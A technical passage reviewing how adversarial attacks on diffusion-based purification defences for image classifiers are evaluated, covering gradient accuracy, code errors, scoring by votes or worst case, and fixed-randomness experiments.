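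Du and colleagues deny that these are full gradients. For discrete purifiers, they say the second loss only approximates the effect of the chain rule. For DiffPure, they say the code still uses the adjoint method.

Adding a term to the loss changes what the attack maximises, but the gradient of the combined loss can still be exact, so the objection about the loss does not show that the gradient is approximate. The code that Du and colleagues print as evidence of an approximation multiplies a recomputed image by the incoming gradient, adds up the result and differentiates the sum. This is a standard way to apply the chain rule exactly, and Kassis and colleagues use it in their own exact method.

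The objection about DiffPure is stronger, because Kassis and colleagues also report that DiffAttack uses the adjoint method for DiffPure. DiffAttack's gradients therefore appear exact in principle for discrete purifiers but approximate for DiffPure.

Kassis and colleagues also ran the experiment that best separates the effect of the gradient from that of the loss. They rebuilt DiffAttack with their own gradients and compared it with a standard attack that used the same gradients. On DiffPure with CIFAR-10, both attacks left 39.45% accuracy under a vote of ten. On GDMP, DiffAttack did slightly better, leaving 14.45% compared with 16.80% for the standard attack. On ImageNet, with one classifier behind DiffPure, it did clearly worse, leaving 42.21% compared with 32.81%. DiffAttack's second loss therefore gives no consistent advantage when the gradients are correct.

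### Mistakes in code for exact gradients

Checkpointing gives exact gradients only if the recomputed steps match the original ones. Kassis and colleagues found several errors in published code that break this match, and corrected them in a toolkit.

One mistake involves rounding. A widely used library for solving these equations stores time in a different number format from the surrounding checkpointing code, so the recomputed steps happen at slightly different times. On one CIFAR-10 image, the resulting gradient error reached 100% of the true gradient's length at DiffPure's usual setting. Kassis and colleagues conclude that the faulty gradient was nearly perpendicular to the true one, but a 100% error does not imply that. Two gradients of equal length that are 60 degrees apart also differ by 100%, and a gradient 60 degrees from the true one would still be of some use to an attacker.

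Another mistake affects guided purifiers such as GDMP, which use the original input at every denoising step. The input therefore affects the result along many paths, but ordinary checkpointing follows only the path through the noisy image. The guidance is often itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which standard software doesn't compute by default.

MimicDiffusion generates the purified image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance, so an attack that ignores guidance has no meaningful gradient. Its published robust accuracy with one classifier was 92.67%, but Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% under a vote over 128 samples when their attack included the guidance gradients.

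They found a different fault in the code for DiffHammer, an attack that Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) proposed as an improvement on EOT. The code runs the purifier with small steps but computes gradients as if the steps had been larger, so each gradient is for the wrong image. A correct surrogate process uses the larger steps both to run the purifier and to compute gradients.

The evidence against other published gradients is weaker. Kassis and colleagues reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05% with ten steps of AutoAttack, compared with 62.11% in the study by Liu and colleagues. They attribute the difference to errors in the earlier gradients, but they also averaged over 128 draws per step, and the 62.11% came from AutoAttack's unreliable selection of images. Liu and colleagues had already reduced accuracy to 48.93% with their own gradients and a longer PGD-EOT attack.

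### Single draws, worst cases and votes

Kassis and colleagues regard scoring on a single draw as statistically invalid, because one draw is weak evidence of how often the defence fails. They report two other scores. Worst-case scoring counts an image as broken if any of N draws is wrong at any step of the attack. The other score uses a majority vote, which they also recommend for running the defence. On their graphics card, ten parallel purifications took 6.54 seconds and a single one took 5.29, so voting over a few draws adds little delay.

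The choice of score affects measured accuracy as much as the choice of gradient. Under BPDA, DiffPure had 32.81% accuracy in the worst case and 72.27% under a vote of ten. With exact gradients, it had 17.19% and 39.45%. Worst-case scoring gives the attacker up to 1,000 chances per image, from ten draws at each of 100 steps, so it counts many accidental mistakes as successful attacks. This score is meaningful for an attacker who can keep submitting new versions of an image, but it exaggerates the damage any one saved image would do.

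Stopping at the first success probably distorts their single-draw figures as well. GDMP had 8.59% accuracy with one draw and 32.81% with a vote of 128. If the defence were right on only 8.59% of new draws, at most about 17% of the images could be right on more than half of their draws. An attacker could then submit the same images to the vote and leave accuracy not far above 17%. The much higher accuracy under the vote suggests that many of the single-draw failures were due to chance.

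The two scores also bear on a disagreement about EOT. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging over all draws weakens an attack, and that it should concentrate on the purifications that are vulnerable. Kassis and colleagues reply that this gives no advantage with correct gradients. Their data support this under a vote, where DiffHammer left DiffPure at 38.28%, three images below the standard attack, and GDMP at 25.39%, well above the standard attack's 16.80%. In the worst case, however, DiffHammer left DiffPure at 10.16%, compared with 17.19% for the standard attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance, but this one is 18 images out of 256. It would also make sense for a selective attack to do better when one failure is enough, and for averaging to do better when most draws have to fail.

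### Perturbations outside the budget

A PGD-EOT score measures robustness only to perturbations within the attack's budget, even with exact gradients and enough draws. Kassis and colleagues demonstrated this with a low-frequency attack, which makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. These broad changes are more likely to survive a purifier's random noise than changes to single pixels, which the noise easily hides. Similarly, averaging two pixels cancels opposite changes but keeps shared ones.

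The attack passes the image through a series of filters, each of which replaces every pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. An ordinary filter uses the same weights everywhere. Here the attacker learns separate weights for each pixel, along with a direct change to the image that the filters then spread out. The search minimises

attack loss + c · max( perceptual distance − 0.05, 0 )

where the attack loss falls as the classifier gets closer to a mistake and c is a large constant. The perceptual distance, called LPIPS, compares images by the features that a trained network extracts from them, and is meant to follow human judgement. There is no penalty until the distance exceeds 0.05, a threshold taken from earlier work, and the attack discards any result above it. It still uses exact gradients averaged over draws, so only the set of allowed images has changed.

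With a vote of 128 on CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 47.72% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack at 8/255 and 3.13% under the low-frequency attack. On ImageNet, accuracy was below 0.4% for every combination of purifier and classifier. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure did not help, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.78%. The ℓ∞ scores can still be correct, because the low-frequency attack may change some pixels by far more than 8/255. Whether these changes are invisible depends on how well LPIPS and its threshold match what people notice.

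*TARO* repeated the attack in 2026 on CIFAR-10, with 20 draws per step. The attack reduced the accuracy of both a one-step denoiser and a version of DiffPure with a newer diffusion model to 0.0%, which supports the original finding. AAOpt was substantially more robust, and a version of TARO that includes AAOpt's model of adversarial perturbations was more robust still. TARO also withstood low-frequency images made to attack the newer DiffPure, but this is an easier test than images designed to attack TARO itself.

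The direct attack on TARO is more informative, but only if its gradients were accurate. If the test used the same one-step approximation as the paper's main evaluation, TARO may have survived because the gradients were poor, as DiffPure once did against BPDA. Repeating the test with checkpointed gradients would show whether this was the case.

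## Experiments that fix the defence's randomness

Even with exact gradients, a PGD-EOT attacker computes gradients on some random draws of the defence, while the evaluator scores the result on another. Fixed-randomness evaluation removes this mismatch by giving the attacker every random value that the defence will use on an image. The attacker runs the attack with those values in place, and the evaluator scores the altered image with the same values. For that one draw, the defence is an ordinary deterministic classifier, so plain PGD works without averaging gradients over draws.

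In 2019, Carlini and colleagues recommended fixing the randomness as a check on the attack. If an attack fails on a single known draw, it is probably faulty, and the evaluator should repair it before attributing the failure to the randomness. Once the attack succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and confirm that the success rate starts to fall.

Fixing the random draw also makes brute-force checks possible. Lucas and colleagues pick a few directions around an image and test a grid of points along them. If the grid search finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradients are suspect. They tried this on a deterministic defence known to mask gradients, an activation function that keeps only the largest values in a layer. Of the images that any of their searches could break, the grid search broke 95% and one run of PGD broke 63%. On an undefended network, one run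 of PGD broke 92%. A two-dimensional grid with 51 values per direction needs at most 2,601 forward passes per image and no gradients, which is feasible even for some purifiers.

Two groups have fixed the random draws to measure how much of a diffusion purifier's robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the noise. Liu and Wei proposed the test in a 2023 draft. Liu and colleagues, a separate group, arrived at it independently in work first posted in 2024.

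### Revealing the noise in stages

Liu and colleagues tested the smaller version of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They showed the attacker the noise that the purifier mixes in at the start (forward noise), the noise it adds at each removal step (reverse noise), both, or neither.

| Noise the attacker knows | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 47.27% |
| Forward only | 45.41% |
| Reverse only | 35.25% |
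| Both | 16.80% |

Revealing both kinds of noise to the attacker lowered accuracy by 30 points, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. Keeping either kind hidden therefore preserves much of the measured robustness. The version that removes noise deterministically has only forward noise, and it lost nearly all its robustness once the attacker knew that noise.

These results count against the usual explanation of purification, which is that the forward noise overwhelms the attacker's perturbation. The defence adds just as much noise when the attacker knows what that noise is, yet most of the robustness disappears. Liu and colleagues conclude that the purifier mainly steers attackers away from the most effective directions and removes perturbations poorly.

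They also compared the directions of the PGD-EOT and fixed-draw attacks. The directions became more similar as PGD-EOT averaged over more draws, though each extra draw increased the similarity by less. The loss rose steeply along the fixed-draw direction and much less along the PGD-EOT direction.

In a further experiment, the attacker knew 128 draws and had to use one perturbation against all of them. They made the perturbation with a single signed gradient step, scaled up to 16/255. It raised the loss far less than a perturbation made for one known draw, which they took as evidence that no single direction works for all noise. This evidence is weak, because a longer search may find perturbations that a single step misses. Their largest PGD-EOT attack cut this purifier's accuracy from 85.94% to 41.02% on draws the attack had not used, so for many images some perturbations work on a large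 share of draws.

### Attacks that do not carry over to other draws

Liu and Wei used the same published diffusion model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Their attacks ran for 40 steps, with 15 draws per step for EOT. On ImageNet, they attacked 200 images at 4/255, using BPDA because exact gradients took too long. In the fixed-draw tests, each image kept its own draw throughout the attack and the scoring.

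| Attack | CIFAR-10, exact gradients | ImageNet, BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| On one fixed draw, scored on another | 77.4% | 66.3% |
| New draw at each step | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| EOT | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| On one fixed draw, scored on the same draw | 23.7% | 29.5% |

They base their view of EOT as a transfer attack on these results. Each random draw makes the defence a different function, so an attacker who doesn't know the draw optimises against one function and faces another. EOT replaces the first function with an average over draws, but the defence still uses a single draw, so the mismatch remains however many draws the attacker averages.

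Correlating the perturbations from different attacks measures how closely they match. A correlation of 1 means two perturbations point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. Perturbations from attacks on two different fixed draws of the defence's randomness had a mean correlation of 0.08, and those from PGD-EOT and a fixed-draw attack had 0.17. The correlation between two random directions in a space of 3,072 pixel values is typically only about 0.02 away from zero, so the perturbations are related, but only weakly.

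EOT is a transfer attack in this sense, but that does not show that it is a poor one. If nobody can know the draw in advance, even the best possible attack is a transfer attack. The argument also treats the loss of the average output as equal to the average loss, although an attacker can average the losses instead, which is a sensible objective against a single-draw defence. On CIFAR-10, EOT left 59.3% accuracy, much lower than the 77.4% left by an attack carried over from one other draw.

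The correlations can also indicate how much better EOT could do. The earlier formula for the angle between gradients treats each draw's direction as a shared mean plus independent scatter. If two single draws have a cosine of 0.08, the formula gives 0.22 for an average of 15 draws and 0.29 for infinitely many. Liu and Wei measured 0.17. By this rough estimate, a more thorough attack would align better with the deciding draw, but no single perturbation would align nearly as well as an attack that knows the draw.

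### The hyperspherical cap model

To explain why alignment matters so much, Liu and Wei model the region of successful perturbations around an image as a cap on a sphere.

1. Take an image that the classifier labels correctly, and consider all perturbations of ℓ2 length ε. They form a sphere around the image.
2. Find an adversarial direction, along which the classifier's scores change much more than along a random direction.
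3. Assume that such directions are rare, so that moving at right angles to this one hardly changes the scores.
4. Assume that a perturbation in the adversarial direction crosses the decision boundary exactly once, at a distance γ no greater than ε.
5. Split any other perturbation into a part along the adversarial direction, of length ε · cos φ, and a part at right angles to it, which has almost no effect. Here φ is the angle between the perturbation and the adversarial direction.

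The perturbation then succeeds when

cos φ > γ / ε

All directions that meet this condition lie within a fixed angle of the adversarial direction and form the cap. The condition is the same as Däubener and Fischer's inequality for linear classifiers, with γ as the distance to the boundary.

For a purifier, each draw has its own adversarial direction and its own cap of perturbations that fool it. A perturbation made on other draws fools this one only if it falls inside that cap. At a correlation of 0.17, the angle between the perturbation and the draw's adversarial direction is about 80 degrees, so the perturbation succeeds only if an attacker who knew the draw could have succeeded with 17% of the budget.

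Liu and Wei tested the model on a CIFAR-10 classifier without a purifier. For each of 1,000 images, they gradually turned a random perturbation towards the adversarial one while keeping its length constant. The model predicts a sudden drop in accuracy at the edge of the cap. Accuracy fell fairly suddenly, typically from 75% to 25% within about a ninth of the path. The drop was more gradual for images close to a decision boundary.

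The evidence from the purifier itself is more limited. Attacks that correlated more with the fixed-draw attack left lower accuracy, but all the attacks made without knowing the draw had correlations below about 0.2. The only other data point was the fixed-draw attack, whose correlation with itself is 1 by definition. Attacks on other draws also did more damage than random mixtures with the same correlation, which Liu and Wei attribute to curved decision boundaries.

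Correlation with one adversarial direction understates what an attack can do. The model allows a draw to have several caps, so two attacks on the same draw from different starting points might both succeed while pointing in quite different directions. Measuring the correlation between such attacks would help in judging how low 0.08 is.

### Robustness that remains when the attacker knows the draw

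A purifier keeps some robustness even when the attacker knows which random noise it drew, and Liu and Wei attribute this to compression. With the noise fixed, the purifier shrank a cloud of slightly altered copies of an image from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24, but when the noise varied, the cloud grew to 3.28. The purified images were also further from the clean original than the attacked images were, so the purifier was not restoring the original.

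This let them predict fixed-draw accuracy without differentiating the purifier. They measured how much the purifier shrinks small random perturbations, then counted the images on which a perturbation shrunk by that factor would be too small to fool the classifier. The predicted accuracy was 26.0%, and the measured accuracy was 23.7%. For a purifier that removes noise deterministically, the prediction was 10.6% and the measured value was 10.9%. For one that skips the forward noise, the prediction was too high, at 40.9% against a measured 34.9%. The agreement suggests the fixed-draw attacks were reasonably effective, although the method may overestimate robustness if purifiers shrink adversarial perturbations less than random ones.

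Using the same noise for a clean and an attacked image also shows how the perturbation changes during purification. *When Does Diffusion Purification Amplify Perturbations?* (2026) found that the two images first move apart during noise removal, then move partly back together near the end. A purifier that slightly shrinks the perturbation on average can therefore still enlarge it at some stage.

### Masking or protection

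Liu and Wei write measured robustness as a sum:

measured robustness = robustness on a known draw + remainder due to randomness

For their EOT attack, this is 59.3% = 23.7% + 35.6%. They regard the first term as genuine robustness and the second as gradient masking that EOT cannot remove. There is a good case for this view, because for about three-quarters of the images, either the defence is already wrong or a perturbation within the budget fools the draw that the defence uses. When the attacker misses this perturbation, it is only because the gradients come from other draws, which resembles the usual definition of gradient masking.

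The opposing view rests on what a real attacker can know. Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a legitimate secret and say an attack must stay within the conditions a defence claims to withstand. Results outside those conditions are useful research but do not break the defence. A perturbation made for one known draw also does fairly little harm on the next, where accuracy was 77.4%. On this view, a draw the attacker cannot predict is part of the protection, just as a secret key is part of a cipher.

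How well this holds depends on the system. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker may learn the seed or internal state of the defence's random number generator, in which case the fixed-draw score is the relevant one. Secrecy also helps less against an attacker who can resubmit images, a risk that Kassis and colleagues emphasise.

The two sides partly disagree about which adversarial examples count. Under the agreed rules, the attacker must choose one perturbation before the defence makes its random draw. If some perturbation fools most draws and PGD-EOT misses it, gradient masking has hidden a real weakness. If every draw has its own adversarial example but no single perturbation works on many draws, not knowing the draw does weaken the attacker.

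### Testing the argument on randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can settle whether a successful fixed-draw attack refutes a defence, because it comes with a proof. Suppose a network gives the true class on a share p of noisy copies of an image, where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. After any perturbation of ℓ2 length r, that share is still at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. If p is 90% and both r and σ are 0.25, the network remains right on at least 61% of new noisy copies. No attack can do better than this, whatever gradients it uses, and a large vote will still return the true class.

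The proof gives no guarantee for any particular noisy copy. For example, an image might have a single pixel value, and the network might err only in stripes 0.001 wide, with one stripe every 0.01. With noise this wide, the noisy value lands in a stripe about 10% of the time, however the pixel is shifted. But an attacker who knows the noise can always reach a stripe by moving the pixel 0.0045 or less. The fixed-draw attack therefore reduces accuracy to 0%, while any perturbation chosen in advance leaves it at about 90%. Better gradients would not close this gap, because no attack on unknown draws can do better.

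An attack that succeeds against fixed draws therefore does not show that a defence fails when its draws are secret. But the purifiers in these tests have no proof comparable to the one for smoothing, so the smoothing example shows only that their gap could be real protection. Liu and colleagues add that smoothing averages its predictions over many noise samples, and this average can be smooth even when the loss surface for each sample is steep, whereas a purifier normally uses one sample.

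Smoothing's proof no longer holds if the defence reuses one set of noise patterns that the attacker knows. In the comparison by Lucas and colleagues, however, this reuse gave PGD no advantage once each vote used about five noisy copies of the input. This is probably because the attacker has to fool most of the copies with one perturbation, and a perturbation that does so will often fool new copies too.

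### Why one score should lie above the other

For a defence that answers from a single draw, there is a fixed order between the two quantities in dispute. Let c(δ, θ) be 1 if the defence classifies an image correctly after perturbation δ on draw θ, and 0 if it does not. Two minimums matter:

A = the minimum over δ of E_θ[ c(δ, θ) ]

B = E_θ[ the minimum over δ of c(δ, θ) ]

A is the lowest expected accuracy an attacker can cause with a single perturbation chosen before the draw. B is the expected accuracy when the attacker chooses the perturbation after seeing the draw. The ordering of A and B follows in three steps.

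1. On any given draw, a particular perturbation leaves accuracy at least as high as the best perturbation for that draw would.
2. Averaging over draws, the expected accuracy under any particular perturbation is at least B.
3. This holds for every perturbation, including the one that achieves A. Therefore A ≥ B.

The same order holds after averaging over a test set, but it can fail for a defence that votes over several draws. Suppose 30% of draws resist every perturbation, but one perturbation fools 60% of draws. Then B is at least 30%, yet a vote over many draws would nearly always be wrong under that perturbation.

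PGD-EOT may not find the best perturbation, so its score on new draws is an upper bound on A, apart from sampling error. An ideal fixed-draw attack would measure B, which is a lower bound on A. A real fixed-draw attack can also miss adversarial examples, which raises its score above B, so the score is only an approximate lower bound on A and could even exceed it.

The gap between PGD-EOT and an ideal fixed-draw attack then has two parts:

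PGD-EOT score − B = (PGD-EOT score − A) + (A − B)

The first part of the gap comes from the weakness of the attack, and the second from the attacker not knowing the defence's draw. Suppose a defence has two equally likely draws and, for every input, each draw has an adversarial example that does not work on the other. Accuracy is then 0% when the attacker knows the draw (B) and 50% under the best attack that does not (A). If PGD-EOT finds neither example, it reports 100% accuracy. Half of the gap between that figure and B is masking, due to the weak attack, and half is protection, due to the secret draw.

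Adding randomness can weaken the attack in two ways. Liu and colleagues added a noisy correction stage to DiffPure, which raised robust accuracy from 55.96% to 59.77% at 8/255 but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by four points. They argue that more varied gradients make the average direction harder to estimate, and that even the exact average is then further from the best direction for any one draw. Testing both versions with the same K and M cannot separate these effects.

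### Applying the order to the measured scores

For the purifier that Liu and Wei tested, A is at most about 59.3% and B is at most about 23.7%. The true accuracy against the best single perturbation can therefore be anywhere from B to 59.3%, a range of at least 35.6 points. Neither score alone is enough to determine how much of that range is protection.

Both accuracy figures are probably too high. Liu and colleagues used the same diffusion model and a similar classifier, with nearly the same accuracy on unaltered images. They measured 16.80% accuracy with known draws, seven points below the earlier figure. With unknown draws, their largest PGD-EOT attack left 41.02%, 18 points below the earlier 59.3%. The classifiers were not identical, but this suggests that about half of the 35.6-point remainder came from a weak attack and that a better EOT attack could remove that half.

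Step size may explain much of that weakness. Liu and Wei used steps of one-thirtieth of the budget, so a pixel starting at its original value needs 30 steps in the same direction to reach its limit. On a fixed draw, the gradient is steady enough for many pixels to reach their limits in 40 steps. When the draws are unknown, the gradient's sign varies more, and steps in opposite directions cancel. In the earlier example, the pixel's gradient has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so averaging 15 draws gives the right sign 65% of the time. At that rate, 40 steps move the pixel only 40% of the way to its limit on average.

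The size of the perturbations fits this explanation. The PGD-EOT images were an average ℓ2 distance of 1.19 from the originals, not much further than the 1.00 for random noise with the same per-pixel limit. Moving every pixel to its limit would give 1.74. Liu and colleagues used steps of a quarter of the limit. Even their smaller attack, with 200 gradients per image instead of 600, reduced accuracy further, to 47.27%.

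After these corrections, this purifier's accuracy under the best single perturbation would be between B, which is at most about 17%, and about 41%. Fixing several draws at once could narrow this range. Suppose the attacker knows n draws and looks for one perturbation that minimises the average accuracy over them. By the same three steps, the expected result of an ideal attack is still at most A, and it rises from B at n = 1 towards A as n grows.

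An evaluator could then score the same perturbation twice, once on the n known draws and once on new ones. If the attack is close to ideal, A should lie between the two scores, apart from sampling error. The experiment with 128 known draws was similar, but it took one gradient step and measured loss instead of accuracy. Twenty steps of PGD on 128 known draws would take 2,560 gradients per image, fewer than the 4,000 in the largest PGD-EOT attack on the same purifier.
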